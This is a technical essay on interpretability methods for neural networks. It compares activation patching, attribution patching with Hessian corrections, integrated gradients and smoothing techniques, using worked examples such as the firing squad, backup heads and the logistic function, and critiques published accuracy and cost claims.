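
An isolated effect is the result of a well-defined experiment. Measuring it takes one extra forward pass, and two researchers who use the same prompts, metric and components should get the same number. Kramár and colleagues describe activation patching as a method of directly computing causal attributions.

One forward pass can measure a group's joint effect as directly as an isolated effect, but it can't measure each member's share. For a²b, IG gives ⅔ of the joint effect to a and ⅓ to b, while Shapley values give ½ to each. Shapley values are at least averages of effects that patching could measure, but preferring them to IG is still a convention, and isolated effects don't require this choice.

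Zhang and Wang's practical argument is that circuit-finding tools rank single components. This describes edge attribution patching well, but is less accurate for their other example, Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC). ACDC removes edges one after another without restoring them, so after the first removal it measures each edge's effect in an already altered model, and interactions influence its decisions.

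Tools that rank components by their isolated effects use the ranking to choose a group, but the top-ranked components may not form the best group, even when the scores are exact. Take M = 3ab + c, with all three components moving from 0 to 1. The isolated effects are 0, 0 and 1, so a search for the best pair would choose c and then pick a or b arbitrarily. That pair raises M by 1, while a and b together would raise it by 3. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* targets isolated effects and also warns that low error in these effects doesn't imply a faithful circuit.

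### The firing squad

Edin and colleagues base their argument for joint effects on Pearl's firing squad, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would kill him. An investigator who considers the soldiers one at a time would conclude that both are innocent.

Let a be 1 if the first soldier fires and 0 if he doesn't, and define b the same way for the second. Then M = a + b − ab is 1 if the prisoner dies and 0 if he lives. When both soldiers are firing, the isolated effect of stopping either one is 0, and the joint effect of stopping both is −1. Both zeros are correct. IG along the joint path and Shapley values both give each soldier −½.

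These halves are also easy to misread, because the prisoner still dies if only one soldier is stopped. The scores would be the same for M = (a + b)/2, where each soldier does half of the damage and stopping one halves it. Joint-path scores can show that both soldiers matter, but not that they are redundant.

The zeros in the two-soldier case depend on the starting point. If neither soldier is firing at first, the isolated effect of making either one fire is 1, so patching in both directions would reveal the redundancy. This doesn't work for every circuit. Suppose a behaviour needs at least one of a and b, and also at least one of c and d. Switching off any one component when all four are on changes nothing, and neither does switching on any one when all four are off. Every isolated effect is therefore 0, although the four components together determine the behaviour.

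### Backup heads

Language models have similar redundancy. Besides attention self-repair, Edin and colleagues list three sources of self-repair that earlier researchers identified: backup attention heads, feed-forward neurons that erase part of other components' output, and the rescaling of activations by normalisation layers.

A backup head does little in a normal run but takes over when another head stops working. Suppose M = a + b, where a is one head's contribution and b = 0.7(1 − a) is the contribution of a later backup head. In the normal run, a is 1, b is 0 and M is 1. Setting a to 0 makes b rise to 0.7, so M falls by only 0.3. Setting b to 0 changes nothing, because it was already 0. Setting a to 0 while holding b at 0 lowers M by 1.

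The value −0.3 correctly measures what the model would lose without a, but it understates what a supplies when the model runs normally. Neither isolated effect shows that b is a backup.

The joint effect here also depends on whether the patches are added to the activations or overwrite them. The patch for b is 0, so b's output can still change in response when the patch is added, and the joint effect is −0.3. Overwriting b's output prevents that change, and the joint effect is −1.

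Edin and colleagues' joint ablations of attention scores are direct evidence that redundancy matters. But the ablations covered only positions within one attention pattern, so they don't show how often whole heads, or the edges between them, are redundant with each other.

### One Hessian-vector product for all components

An analyst who uses the HVP correction can switch from isolated to joint effects by accident. The correction for component i is ½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, and computing it exactly takes a separate product for each component. It's tempting to combine all the patches into one vector δ, compute Hδ once, and use component i's part of the result. That part is

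(Hδ)ᵢ = Hᵢᵢδᵢ + Σⱼ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ Hᵢⱼδⱼ

and half of its dot product with δᵢ is

½ δᵢᵀ(Hδ)ᵢ = ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ₍ⱼ≠ᵢ₎ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The first term is the intended correction. The second is half of component i's interactions with the other components. Adding the first-order estimate to these two terms gives the formula for IG when the Hessian is constant, so the batched scores in the running example are 3 and 1.

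The table compares the two calculations on this example and on firing squads. For three soldiers, M = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

| Function and change | Isolated effects | HVP, one component at a time | HVP, all at once | Joint-path IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + a² + 2ab, from 0 to 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Two soldiers, from firing to not firing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −½, −½ | −½, −½ |
| Three soldiers, from firing to not firing | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −⅓, −⅓, −⅓ |

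In the first two rows, the batched scores are wrong as measures of isolated effects but equal the joint-path scores. When three soldiers fire, all the second derivatives are 0, so neither version of the correction detects the redundancy.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* describes a way to recover the Hessian's diagonal from batched products. It gives each component a random sign, multiplies the Hessian by the vector of signs, and multiplies each entry of the result by that component's sign. The two signs cancel in the diagonal term, while the cross terms vary in sign and average toward zero over many draws. In the example, equal signs give 4 and 2, and opposite signs give 0 and −2. Their averages, 2 and 0, are the diagonal entries of H.

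With many components, the cross terms add a lot of noise. For each head in Qwen3-8B on the IOI task, the same paper divides the combined size of the cross terms (the square root of their summed squares) by the size of the head's own second derivative. The median ratio is 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152. At a ratio of 77.2, reducing the noise to the size of the curvature would take about 6,000 draws, while 1,152 separate Hessian-vector products would give every diagonal term exactly. But the median may overstate the problem for the heads that matter most. On factual completion, corrections from only 400 draws, spread over 50 prompts, reduced the error in heads' average effects by 46%.

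### Which computation produced the published results

Zhang and Wang's theory is about isolated effects. Their Proposition 2 bounds the error in the sum of these effects for a workflow that corrects only the components whose estimated curvature term is large relative to the first-order estimate. The correction uses only diagonal blocks. In the running example, M has no third-order terms, so correcting both components should leave no error. Correcting them separately does give the right sum, 2, but correcting them in a batch gives 4, so the guarantee doesn't apply to batched corrections.

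An appendix to the paper describes a batched calculation that computes one Hessian-vector product (HVP) for all components and projects it to get each component's score. The reported timings are consistent with this. On GPT-2 Small, attribution patching takes 0.4 seconds per prompt and the HVP correction takes 1.1 seconds, far too little time to compute a separate product for each of the 144 heads.

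The accuracy results suggest that the Hessian-vector products were computed separately rather than in a batch. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correction reduced the median error for attention heads from 5.4% to 0.5%. A batched correction would usually have made the estimates worse if the cross terms in that model were even roughly as large as in Qwen3-8B and didn't mostly cancel. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models and tasks differ.

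Zhang and Wang state that they used exact isolated scores for edges in their tests on a circuit-finding benchmark. They don't say this about their other error figures. Perhaps the timings come from batched products and most of the error figures from separate ones. In that case, the claimed speed and accuracy come from different calculations. The released code should show which calculation produced each table.

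That explanation doesn't account for the error of about 41% that ten-step IG and the five-step HVP correction share on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B. If all the heads moved together along the path, both methods would approach the joint-path scores, and adding steps wouldn't close the gap to the isolated effects. But Zhang and Wang describe their IG baseline as moving one component at a time, so joint movement could explain the error only if their code differs from the description.

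### Patching small groups

Comparisons between attribution methods would be easier to interpret if researchers first stated the intervention they want to predict. They would need to specify which components change, which run supplies the new values, and whether the patch adds to an activation or overwrites it. For the backup head, this last choice changed the joint effect from −0.3 to −1.

Researchers could also measure how far the two standards differ in practice. For ten heads, measuring every pair's interaction takes 55 runs per prompt, 10 for the single heads and 45 for the pairs. Pairs would miss cases where any one of three heads can produce the effect alone, because patching two leaves the third working, but patching every group of three takes only 120 more runs. If the interactions are close to 0, isolated and joint-path scores will nearly agree, and the choice of standard will matter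 little for those heads.

The ten heads shouldn't all come from the top of an isolated ranking, since two redundant heads could both be near the bottom. Subtracting the separate HVP scores from the batched ones could help find them, because the difference is half of a component's total interaction with the others. This difference is 1 for both a and b in the running example, and −½ for each soldier in the two-soldier squad. A head with a small isolated effect but a large difference would be a good candidate for joint patching. This method would still miss squads of three and heads whose positive and negative interactions cancel, so it would be sensible to include some of the highest-scoring heads from joint-path IG too.

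## Where second derivatives fail to describe the model

When three soldiers fire, all the second derivatives are 0, although stopping all three would save the prisoner. The Hessian describes how the slopes of M change very near one point, and the model may behave quite differently at the far end of a patch. In ReLU networks, the Hessian is 0 at almost every point. In smooth networks, which include most language models, correcting with the Hessian usually improves the estimates for small patches but can make them worse for large ones.

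### ReLU networks

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the inputs, so all second derivatives are 0. The slopes change only at the boundaries between regions, where the second derivatives don't exist. The features can still interact strongly. Take

f = ReLU(x + y − 1)

with both features moving from 0 to 1. Moving either feature alone leaves f at 0, and moving both raises it to 1. The four-run formula therefore gives an interaction of 1, but the Hessian is 0 everywhere except on the line x + y = 1.

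IG still works here because it uses only first derivatives. Both are 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so each feature gets ½. But Integrated Hessians (IH) fails, because its off-diagonal entries are 0 and its diagonal entries are about 0.15 each, which sum to about 0.31 instead of 1. A method that measures interactions from the raw Hessian also detects none.

Most language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU, so they avoid the problem in its pure form. The problem can return with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to find feature directions, because these often use ReLUs or keep only the largest activations. Zhang and Wang note that this adds another source of curvature and leave measuring its size to future work.

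### Replacing ReLU with softplus

The usual remedy is to keep the trained weights and replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β makes softplus bend more sharply. Softplus differs most from ReLU at z = 0, where it is too high by (log 2)/β. The table shows how replacing ReLU with softplus changes the example.

| Function | Interaction (four runs) | Second derivative at (1, 1) | Second derivative at (½, ½) |
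|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.86 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 25 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | undefined |

With β = 1, the Hessian is similar at both points, but the function has lost three-quarters of its interaction. Raising β to 100 nearly restores the original function but confines the curvature to a narrow ridge, which a Hessian computed at the input misses completely.

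Averaging along a path helps, because the area under the ridge settles down as β grows even though its height doesn't. The off-diagonal entries of IH approach 0.17 each and the whole table again adds up to 1. (IH still reports only about a third of the interaction, for the reasons that make it report half of a product.) But some of the sample points have to land on the ridge. Janizek and colleagues prove that for a one-layer softplus network with d features, the number of points needed for an error of at most ε is at most proportional to

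dβ²/ε

Halving β therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, although Janizek and colleagues report the same pattern in them. So a smaller β reduces computation, but it also reduces fidelity to the original model.

Janizek and colleagues defend the replacement by citing a 2019 proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that switching a trained network from ReLU to softplus barely changes its outputs or first-order attributions. The proof can't be extended to second derivatives, because the ReLU network has none for the softplus network to match. In the example with β = 10, the outputs at all four corners are within 0.07 of the original, but the second derivative at (½, ½) is 2.5 and grows with β.

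Mehrotra and colleagues found that softplus produced noisy interaction patterns in H-Sets, so they used a different formula. As printed, that formula rises from 0 to 1 as z increases towards 0, drops back to 0 at z = 0, then rises to 1 again, so it isn't a smooth ReLU. It looks more like an approximation to the slope of a ReLU. If their code uses it as the slope and ignores the drop, the second derivatives across the bend add up to 2, while the slope of a ReLU rises by only 1.

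### SmoothHess

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, object that softplus smooths each neuron separately, which gives the user little control over how the whole function changes. They smooth the output instead. The smoothed function at x is the average of f over points drawn from a normal distribution with mean x and covariance Σ, and SmoothHess is the Hessian of that function.

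Averaging the Hessians at the random points would be useless, since each of them is 0. Torop and colleagues use gradients instead:

1. Draw a random perturbation η.
2. Compute the ordinary gradient of f at x + η.
3. Multiply Σ⁻¹η by the transposed gradient, which gives a full matrix.
4. Average these matrices over many draws, then average the result with its own transpose to make it symmetric.

The calculation amounts to a linear regression of the gradient on the perturbation. If the slope in x tends to be higher at points where y is higher, the regression captures this, even though the slope is constant within each region. Stein's lemma already connected this average to the Hessian, but only for functions with continuous gradients. Torop and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the average equals the Hessian of the smoothed function, and they bound the number of samples needed.

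In a toy experiment, Torop and colleagues used a six-layer ReLU network that had memorised a function of two features whose interaction differs by quadrant: 5, 3, 12 and −10. At the origin, where the quadrants meet, SmoothHess gave about 2.5, the average of the four, at nearly every level of smoothing. The softplus Hessian gave 2.5 only within a narrow range of β. They also report that SmoothHess models the outputs of image classifiers better than softplus does.

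This is good evidence that SmoothHess weights the surrounding points evenly. But 2.5 doesn't match the interaction in any quadrant, and it hides the quadrant where the interaction is −10. The result also depends on the width of the noise. For f = ReLU(x + y − 1) at (1, 1), noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a mixed second derivative of 0.21, while a standard deviation of 0.1 gives practically 0 because the noise almost never reaches the boundary.

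When the number of features d is large, nearly all the random points lie at about the same distance from x, which is the standard deviation times √d. For a digit image with 784 pixels and a standard deviation of 0.1, that distance is 2.8. Torop and colleagues use this to choose the radius they study. But most points at that distance from a photograph are noisy images, and the network's behaviour there may not matter to the person asking for an explanation.

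### Whether the smoothed model is still the model

A smoothed Hessian correctly describes a slightly different function. Smoothing seems fine for finding pairs of features to test, because a researcher can then run the original network with those features switched on and off. It's harder to justify reporting the size of a smoothed second derivative as the size of an interaction, since the values in the table above range from 0 to 25 for an interaction of 1. The definition of the score should specify β or Σ, just as it should specify the baseline.

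Another argument for taking explanations from the smoothed model is that large curvature lets someone alter a gradient-based explanation without noticeably altering the output, since a small change η in the input shifts the gradient by about Hη. The function max(x, y), which a ReLU network can compute exactly, is an extreme case. At (1.001, 1) its gradient is (1, 0), so x gets all the credit. At (1, 1.001) the output is the same, but the gradient is (0, 1), so y gets all the credit. The Hessian is 0 at both points, so it does not reveal this sensitivity.

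Replacing the ReLU with a softplus (β = 10) changes the two gradients to about (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), and the manipulation no longer works. It also raises the output from 1.00 to 1.07. The stable explanation may well be more useful, but it describes a different function from the one the network computes.

### Patches that are too large

In smooth networks the Hessian exists, but it describes the model accurately only near the point where it is computed. The clearest failure that Zhang and Wang report is Pythia-410M on the John-and-Mary task (IOI). On the five heads with the largest true effects, correcting attribution patching with one Hessian-vector product (HVP) raised its error from 22.34% to 47.48%. Splitting the patch into five equal steps and recomputing the gradient and HVP at the start of each reduced the error to 18.03%.

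This can happen with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is steep near x = 0 but almost flat far from it. The table gives the same methods' results for three moves of length 8. The last column is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, a reliability score that Zhang and Wang use to flag untrustworthy estimates.

| Move | First-order estimate | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | True change | Reliability score |
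|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 7 | 1.57 | 4.48 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| 0 to 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 to 0 | −0.003 | −0.013 | −0.48 | −0.50 | 4.0 |

In the first row, the slope is still increasing at −1, so the second-order term is positive and adds 2.91 to an estimate that was already too high. The slope starts to fall at x = 0, but a Hessian computed at −1 doesn't reflect that change. In the last row, the function is so flat at 8 that the correction is close to zero.

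Adding more terms wouldn't help with these moves, because the Taylor series of the logistic function around 0 converges only for changes smaller than π. Stopping at the third-order term gives a change of −8.67 for the move from 0 to 8. Five steps work because each step is only 1.6 long.

Zhang and Wang likewise attribute the Pythia result to patches that exceed the Taylor series' radius of convergence. They add that a third-order expansion also fails on this task, but give no error figures for it. Another of their results fits this explanation. On Pythia-1B, one-step correction reduced the median error from about 13% to 1.5% with two kinds of patch, but only from 42.6% to 34.0% in a small run with unusually large patches.

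Overshooting can't explain all of the error on Pythia-410M. If the remainder caused all of it, going from 5 steps to 20 should cut the bound on the error sixteenfold. But the error was still 17.57% when Zhang and Wang took the median of the estimates from 5, 10 and 20 steps. Something other than the number of steps accounts for most of the error that is left, as with IG on the same task.

The main defence of the correction is that this failure is rare. Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task, and a single step increased the error on the top five heads only for Pythia-410M on IOI. Elsewhere, the reductions in error range from large (7.41% to 0.62% on Greater-Than in Gemma-2-2B) to slight (53.19% to 50.50% on factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B).

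The error that remains after correction also depends on the metric M. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, it was 9.4% with the raw logit and 15.4% with the log-probability. Zhang and Wang attribute the difference to the final softmax, because the second-order term captures only part of its curvature.

### How far to trust the cubic bound

The bound on the remainder, L₃‖δ‖³/6, should show when a patch is too large, but nobody knows L₃, the fastest rate at which the Hessian changes along the patch, for a real model. Zhang and Wang estimated it from the start, middle and end of each patch. With their estimate, the remainder exceeded the bound for 17.6% of the 2,877 head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 5% of the 4,152 in Gemma-2-2B. The median bound was 3.4 times the actual remainder in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma-2-2B.

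A true upper bound can't fail, so these failures come from the estimate or from numerical error. Zhang and Wang point out that their estimate can only be too low, because it uses a single direction. But for a single patch, the remainder depends only on how the Hessian acts along δ, so they probed the relevant direction. The estimate's greater weakness is that it uses only three sample points. Zhang and Wang report that failures were concentrated in GPT-2's first layer, where the median estimate of L₃ was 0.065, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 in the middle layers. But with 12 heads and 20 prompts, that layer can account for at most 240 of the 507 failures. Rounding may explain some of the others, since the median remainder was only 0.000018.

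For the logistic function between 0 and 8, probing the Hessian at 0, 4 and 8 gives an estimated L₃ of 0.0043 and a bound of 0.36 on the remainder, but the actual remainder is 1.50. The estimate is too low because the Hessian changes fastest just after 0, between the first two probes. The correct L₃ of 0.125 gives a valid bound of 10.7, but this is 21 times the true change in the function, so it is of little use to the analyst.

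Zhang and Wang report this check for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B but not for Pythia-410M, where the correction overshot. It would be more informative there.

### A score of zero with a threefold error

The same move is a counterexample to the reliability score. At x = 0 the logistic function has slope ¼ and second derivative 0, so the first-order estimate is 8 · ¼ = 2 and the second-order term is 0. The score is therefore 0, the best possible value, even though the true change is 0.4997 and the estimate is about four times that. An analyst who corrects only components with high scores would not correct this estimate, and correcting it with one Hessian-vector product would not change it.

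*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* contains an equation that makes the gap explicit. The paper writes the error of attribution patching for one component as

½ f″(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) (f″(t) − f″(0)) dt

where f(t) is the metric after a fraction t of the patch. The reliability score uses only the first term. In the counterexample that term is 0 and the integral is −1.5.

Zhang and Wang allow for this case by excluding components whose second-order term is 0 from their guarantee for the score and recommending the cubic bound for them. But with L₃ estimated from three points, the bound is also too low here. The exclusion is too narrow, because the score can be misleadingly low even when the second-order term isn't 0. For any starting point within about 0.15 of 0, a move of 8 has a score below 0.3, the higher of the two thresholds they recommend. Starting from 0.1, for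 example, the score is 0.20, while the estimate is 2.00 and the true change is 0.47.

Published measurements give only a partial estimate of how often this happens in language models. Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them, including 89% of those with a relative error above 50%. By those percentages, the score missed roughly 64 components with large errors. That's a small share, but they could matter if they include heads with large effects. About two-thirds of the flagged components had errors of 50% or less, and flagging them wastes computation but does no other harm.

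### When the Hessian changed image explanations

Researchers asked whether second-order terms matter well before anyone applied them to patching. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, introduced CAFO and CASO, the first- and second-order methods that later served as rivals in the H-Sets experiments. They explained the classifier's loss rather than a logit. For a ReLU network, its Hessian has an exact formula:

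H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

where p holds the class probabilities and W holds the gradients of the logits. All of this curvature comes from the softmax. An interaction like the one in ReLU(x + y − 1) lies in the logits, whose second derivatives are 0, so it adds no curvature of its own. A nonzero Hessian is therefore no guarantee that a method can see the interactions inside a ReLU network.

Singla and colleagues prove that the Hessian term makes almost no difference when there are many classes and the prediction is confident. Suppose there are c classes and each wrong one has a small probability ε. The matrix in the middle of the formula then has one eigenvalue of about cε, whose eigenvector corresponds to the gradient of the loss, while the other eigenvalues are no larger than about ε. Multiplying the gradient by the Hessian therefore changes its length but hardly its direction, and a saliency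 map shows only the direction.

Singla and colleagues compared first- and second-order maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, after removing the term that makes the maps sparse. The maps were nearly the same when the classifier was confident and differed considerably when it wasn't. Part of the agreement may come from the optimisation. To keep the problem solvable, they add a penalty that grows with the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, L. With their settings, the Hessian can change the relative weight of two directions by a factor of at most 1 + L/20. As confidence approaches 100%, L approaches 0, so the maps would converge even if the Hessian favoured different directions from the gradient.

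A difference between two maps doesn't show which one is better. Singla and colleagues conjecture that the second-order map is more faithful when confidence is low, because it accounts for curvature. Mehrotra and colleagues later found identical faithfulness scores for CAFO and CASO to two decimal places, but this doesn't settle the question because they used only correctly classified images. Most of those predictions were probably confident, and the theory predicts no difference in such cases. A fair test would use low-confidence images and compare each map with the measured effect of changing the pixels.

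### Checking the rest of the path

For smooth models, one safeguard that takes little compute is to calculate the third-order term as a warning, without adding it to the estimate. For the logistic move from 0 to 8, this term is −10.7, more than five times the first-order estimate, so it would reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the reliability score. It wouldn't help with ReLU networks, where all the higher derivatives are also 0 almost everywhere, or on a very flat stretch of a smooth function.

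A more reliable check compares estimates from one step, several steps and IG along the same one-component path. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* makes this comparison for Gemma-2-9B. In each of three layers, it corrects the 256 neurons with the largest first-order estimates and leaves the other 14,080 uncorrected. The table shows the total error over all neurons as a share of their total effect.

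| Task | Attribution patching | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | Eight-point IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.474% | 1.321% | 1.313% | 1.313% |
| Factual completion | 1.828% | 1.758% | 1.757% | 1.757% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.404% | 1.029% | 0.928% | 0.924% |

IG gives the same errors with four points as with eight, so the last column is probably close to the best that correcting these 256 neurons can achieve. One step gives 95% of the possible improvement on IOI, 99% on factual completion and 78% on subject–verb agreement. Second derivatives at the starting point therefore describe most of what attribution patching misses for these neurons, and subject–verb agreement is the task where extra steps are worth considering.

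Every paper that proposes a second-order correction could report a table like this one, broken down by patch size. The sample should include components with low reliability scores and small first-order estimates, since the neurons in this comparison all had large estimates. A random sample would be enough, and patching every component would make the correction unnecessary.

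## Whether a correction costs less than measuring the effect

Patching every component gives exact isolated effects, so a correction is only worth running if it is faster than patching. A correction that needs a separate Hessian-vector product (HVP) for each component is usually slower.

### Counting passes

Suppose an analyst wants the isolated effects of N components on one prompt. Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, which implies that one backward pass takes about as much as two forward passes. The table uses that conversion and includes the two forward passes that record the activations.

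| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total for 144 heads, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Activation patching | N + 2 | 0 | 146 |
| HVP correction, one component at a time | 2 | N + 1 | 292 |
| Five-step HVP correction, one at a time | 4N + 2 | 9N + 1 | 3,172 |
| Ten-point IG, one at a time | 10N + 2 | 10N | 4,322 |
| HVP correction, all at once | 2 | 2 | 6 |
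| Five-point joint-path IG | 7 | 5 | 17 |

The count for separate products is low because it assumes that the software computes the gradient once and reuses its graph for every product, and that the second backward pass takes no longer than the first. Even so, correcting the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small takes twice as much computation as patching them, and the result is still an approximation. The computation for the methods in the last two rows doesn't grow with N, but these methods include interactions between components, so they estimate a different quantity.

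Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each neuron in a large model doesn't help either, because the number of products grows with N, just as the number of patching runs does.

Zhang and Wang count backward passes per component. On their scale, attribution patching and each IG point take 1, and each HVP step takes 2. Activation patching would take about ½, less than anything else on the scale. But their table of rival corrections lists the HVP correction as needing 3 times as much compute as attribution patching, and activation patching as needing N times as much. The factor of 3 is correct only if a single product covers all the components.

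One advantage of separate products is that, with the first- and second-order terms for a patch, an analyst can estimate the effect of any fraction of that patch without another pass. Activation patching needs a new run for each fraction.

### What the published timings cover

Zhang and Wang report that one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. These times suggest a separate Hessian-vector product for each attention head, rather than one per prompt. None of these experiments used more than 200 prompts, so with one product per prompt, 28.7 hours would mean at least 8.6 minutes per product, compared with 8.9 seconds per prompt on Pythia-2.8B. With 200 prompts and a separate product for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, 28.7 hours would mean about half a second per product.

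Zhang and Wang don't break down the hours, which may also include the activation patching used to measure the true effects. Either way, most of the time must have gone to operations that run once per head. If those operations were the Hessian-vector products, activation patching would have taken between a fifth and half as long, depending on how much computation the products shared.

Scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small on 100 examples took 1.6 seconds with attribution patching and 5.8 seconds with the one-step HVP correction. The five-step correction took only 4.5 seconds, so fixed overheads probably account for most of the time. A separate product for each edge and example would mean over 3 million products, so these timings can only be for joint products. The circuit-benchmark results in the same paper use isolated edge scores, so the 5.8 seconds doesn't apply to them.

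Zhang and Wang also estimate that a selective workflow, which corrects only the edges with a reliability score above 0.3, takes about 1.9 seconds. This estimate seems to include only the time spent correcting those edges. But the numerator of the score is the size of the correction itself, so scoring a component requires the same Hessian-vector product as correcting it. An analyst who has all the scores can therefore correct every component without computing any more products.

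In tests on Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, correcting only the flagged components reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, while correcting every attention head reduced it by 72%, 90% and 90%. Correcting selectively would save time only if the flagging used something faster to compute than the exact score.

### Second-order accuracy from one gradient

The midpoint rule also gives second-order accuracy without second derivatives. The analyst takes the gradient halfway along the patch and multiplies it by δ. For the isolated effect of a in the running example, M = a + a² + 2ab, the slope with respect to a is 2 at a = ½ and b = 0. The patch is 1, so the estimate is 2, which is exact.

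The bound on its error takes four steps:

1. Let f(t) = M(x + tδ). The true effect is the integral of f′(t) from 0 to 1.
2. Expand the slope around the halfway point: f′(t) = f′(½) + (t − ½) f″(½) + r(t).
3. The middle term is negative in the first half and positive in the second, so it integrates to 0.
4. If the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance between any two points on the path, then |r(t)| is at most L₃‖δ‖³(t − ½)²/2. This integrates to L₃‖δ‖³/24.

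The bound for the one-step HVP correction is L₃‖δ‖³/6, four times the midpoint bound. Zhang and Wang assume something slightly weaker, limiting only how far the Hessian moves from its value at the start of the patch. Under that assumption, the midpoint bound rises to L₃‖δ‖³/8, which is still smaller than theirs.

For isolated effects, the midpoint rule, like the correction, takes more computation than measuring the effect directly. It needs a forward pass with half the patch and then a backward pass, while a single forward pass with the whole patch gives the exact answer. The rule makes more sense for joint-path scores, where one gradient gives estimates for every component. In the running example, the slopes at a = b = ½ are 3 and 1, which equal the IG scores.

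### The matched-cost comparison with IG

The choice of integration rule matters even more with several sample points. Splitting a patch into K steps reduces the HVP bound to L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). Taking S gradients at the midpoints of equal intervals reduces IG's midpoint bound to L₃‖δ‖³/(24S²). On Zhang and Wang's scale, five HVP steps take as much compute as ten IG points. The HVP bound is then L₃‖δ‖³/150, and the IG bound is L₃‖δ‖³/2400, which is 16 times smaller.

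But that only holds for midpoints. The usual Riemann sum samples the end of each interval, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/S instead of 1/S². The table shows each rule's results on two of the moves along the logistic function where the one-step correction failed.

| Method | Move from 0 to 8 | Move from −1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 0.500 | 0.730 |
| One-step HVP | 2.000 | 4.480 |
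| One midpoint gradient | 0.141 | 0.361 |
| Five-step HVP | 0.524 | 0.773 |
| Ten-point IG, interval ends | 0.400 | 0.647 |
| Ten-point IG, midpoints | 0.500 | 0.733 |

At the same nominal cost, IG is less accurate than the five-step correction with one rule and more accurate with the other.

Zhang and Wang compared five HVP steps with ten IG points on nine combinations of model and task. They report that the methods tied on seven and that the HVP correction won on two, by 0.34 percentage points on the John-and-Mary task (IOI) in GPT-2 and by 0.22 points on IOI in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They don't say which integration rule they used for IG. If they sampled the ends of the intervals, the rule could explain both wins. For a quadratic metric, IG with ten such points has a tenth of the error of attribution patching. Attribution patching had an error of 18.07% on IOI in GPT-2, and a tenth of that is 1.8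 points, about five times the HVP correction's margin there.

The statistics are also weaker than the count suggests. The second win has a one-sided p-value of 0.041, which wouldn't be significant after adjusting for nine tests. Some of the printed numbers conflict. On Greater-Than in GPT-2, the errors are 23.33% for the HVP correction and 32.98% for IG, but the same table lists the difference as 0.16 points and the result as a tie.

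In Zhang and Wang's results for IOI in Pythia-410M, HVP steps didn't save compute over IG. Five HVP steps had an error of 18.03%, while ten IG points, which take the same compute, had an error of 17.26%. Zhang and Wang's stronger claim, that HVP gives better accuracy with 3.5 times less compute, is based on comparing the five HVP steps with 35 IG points, which had an error of 18.47%.

They also call per-head IG infeasible on the largest models, at about 25 GPU-days per task. Yet they ran the five-step correction on all four of their large-model tasks, and by their own count it takes as much compute as ten-point IG. They explain that each HVP step reuses local curvature information, but their algorithm computes a new gradient and a new product at every step. The 25 days may reflect a slow implementation of IG.

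### Guided-AP: measure a few, shift the rest

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* proposes a method, Guided-AP, that uses activation patching itself to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so a small sample can show how far to shift the estimates that nobody measures. For a layer of feed-forward neurons, the method works like this:

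1. Run attribution patching on every neuron.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, split them into eight equal groups, and draw eight at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons and record the error of each estimate.
4. Patch another 192 neurons, choosing those with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median of the 64 errors to every estimate that is still unmeasured.

Using the median rather than the mean matters because a few errors are very large. If five errors are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 46, shifting the estimates by the median of 1 reduces the total error from 50 to 45, while shifting them by the mean of 10 raises it to 72. In the experiments, the median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

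The sample can stay small no matter how many neurons there are. With 64 measurements, the paper's bound gives at least a 98.8% chance that the sample median falls between the 30th and 70th percentiles of all the errors. But the sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead used the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, the shift raised the overall error in eight of the nine combinations.

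A simple alternative to Guided-AP is to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates, using the same running time. Compared with this alternative, Guided-AP reduced the mean absolute error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

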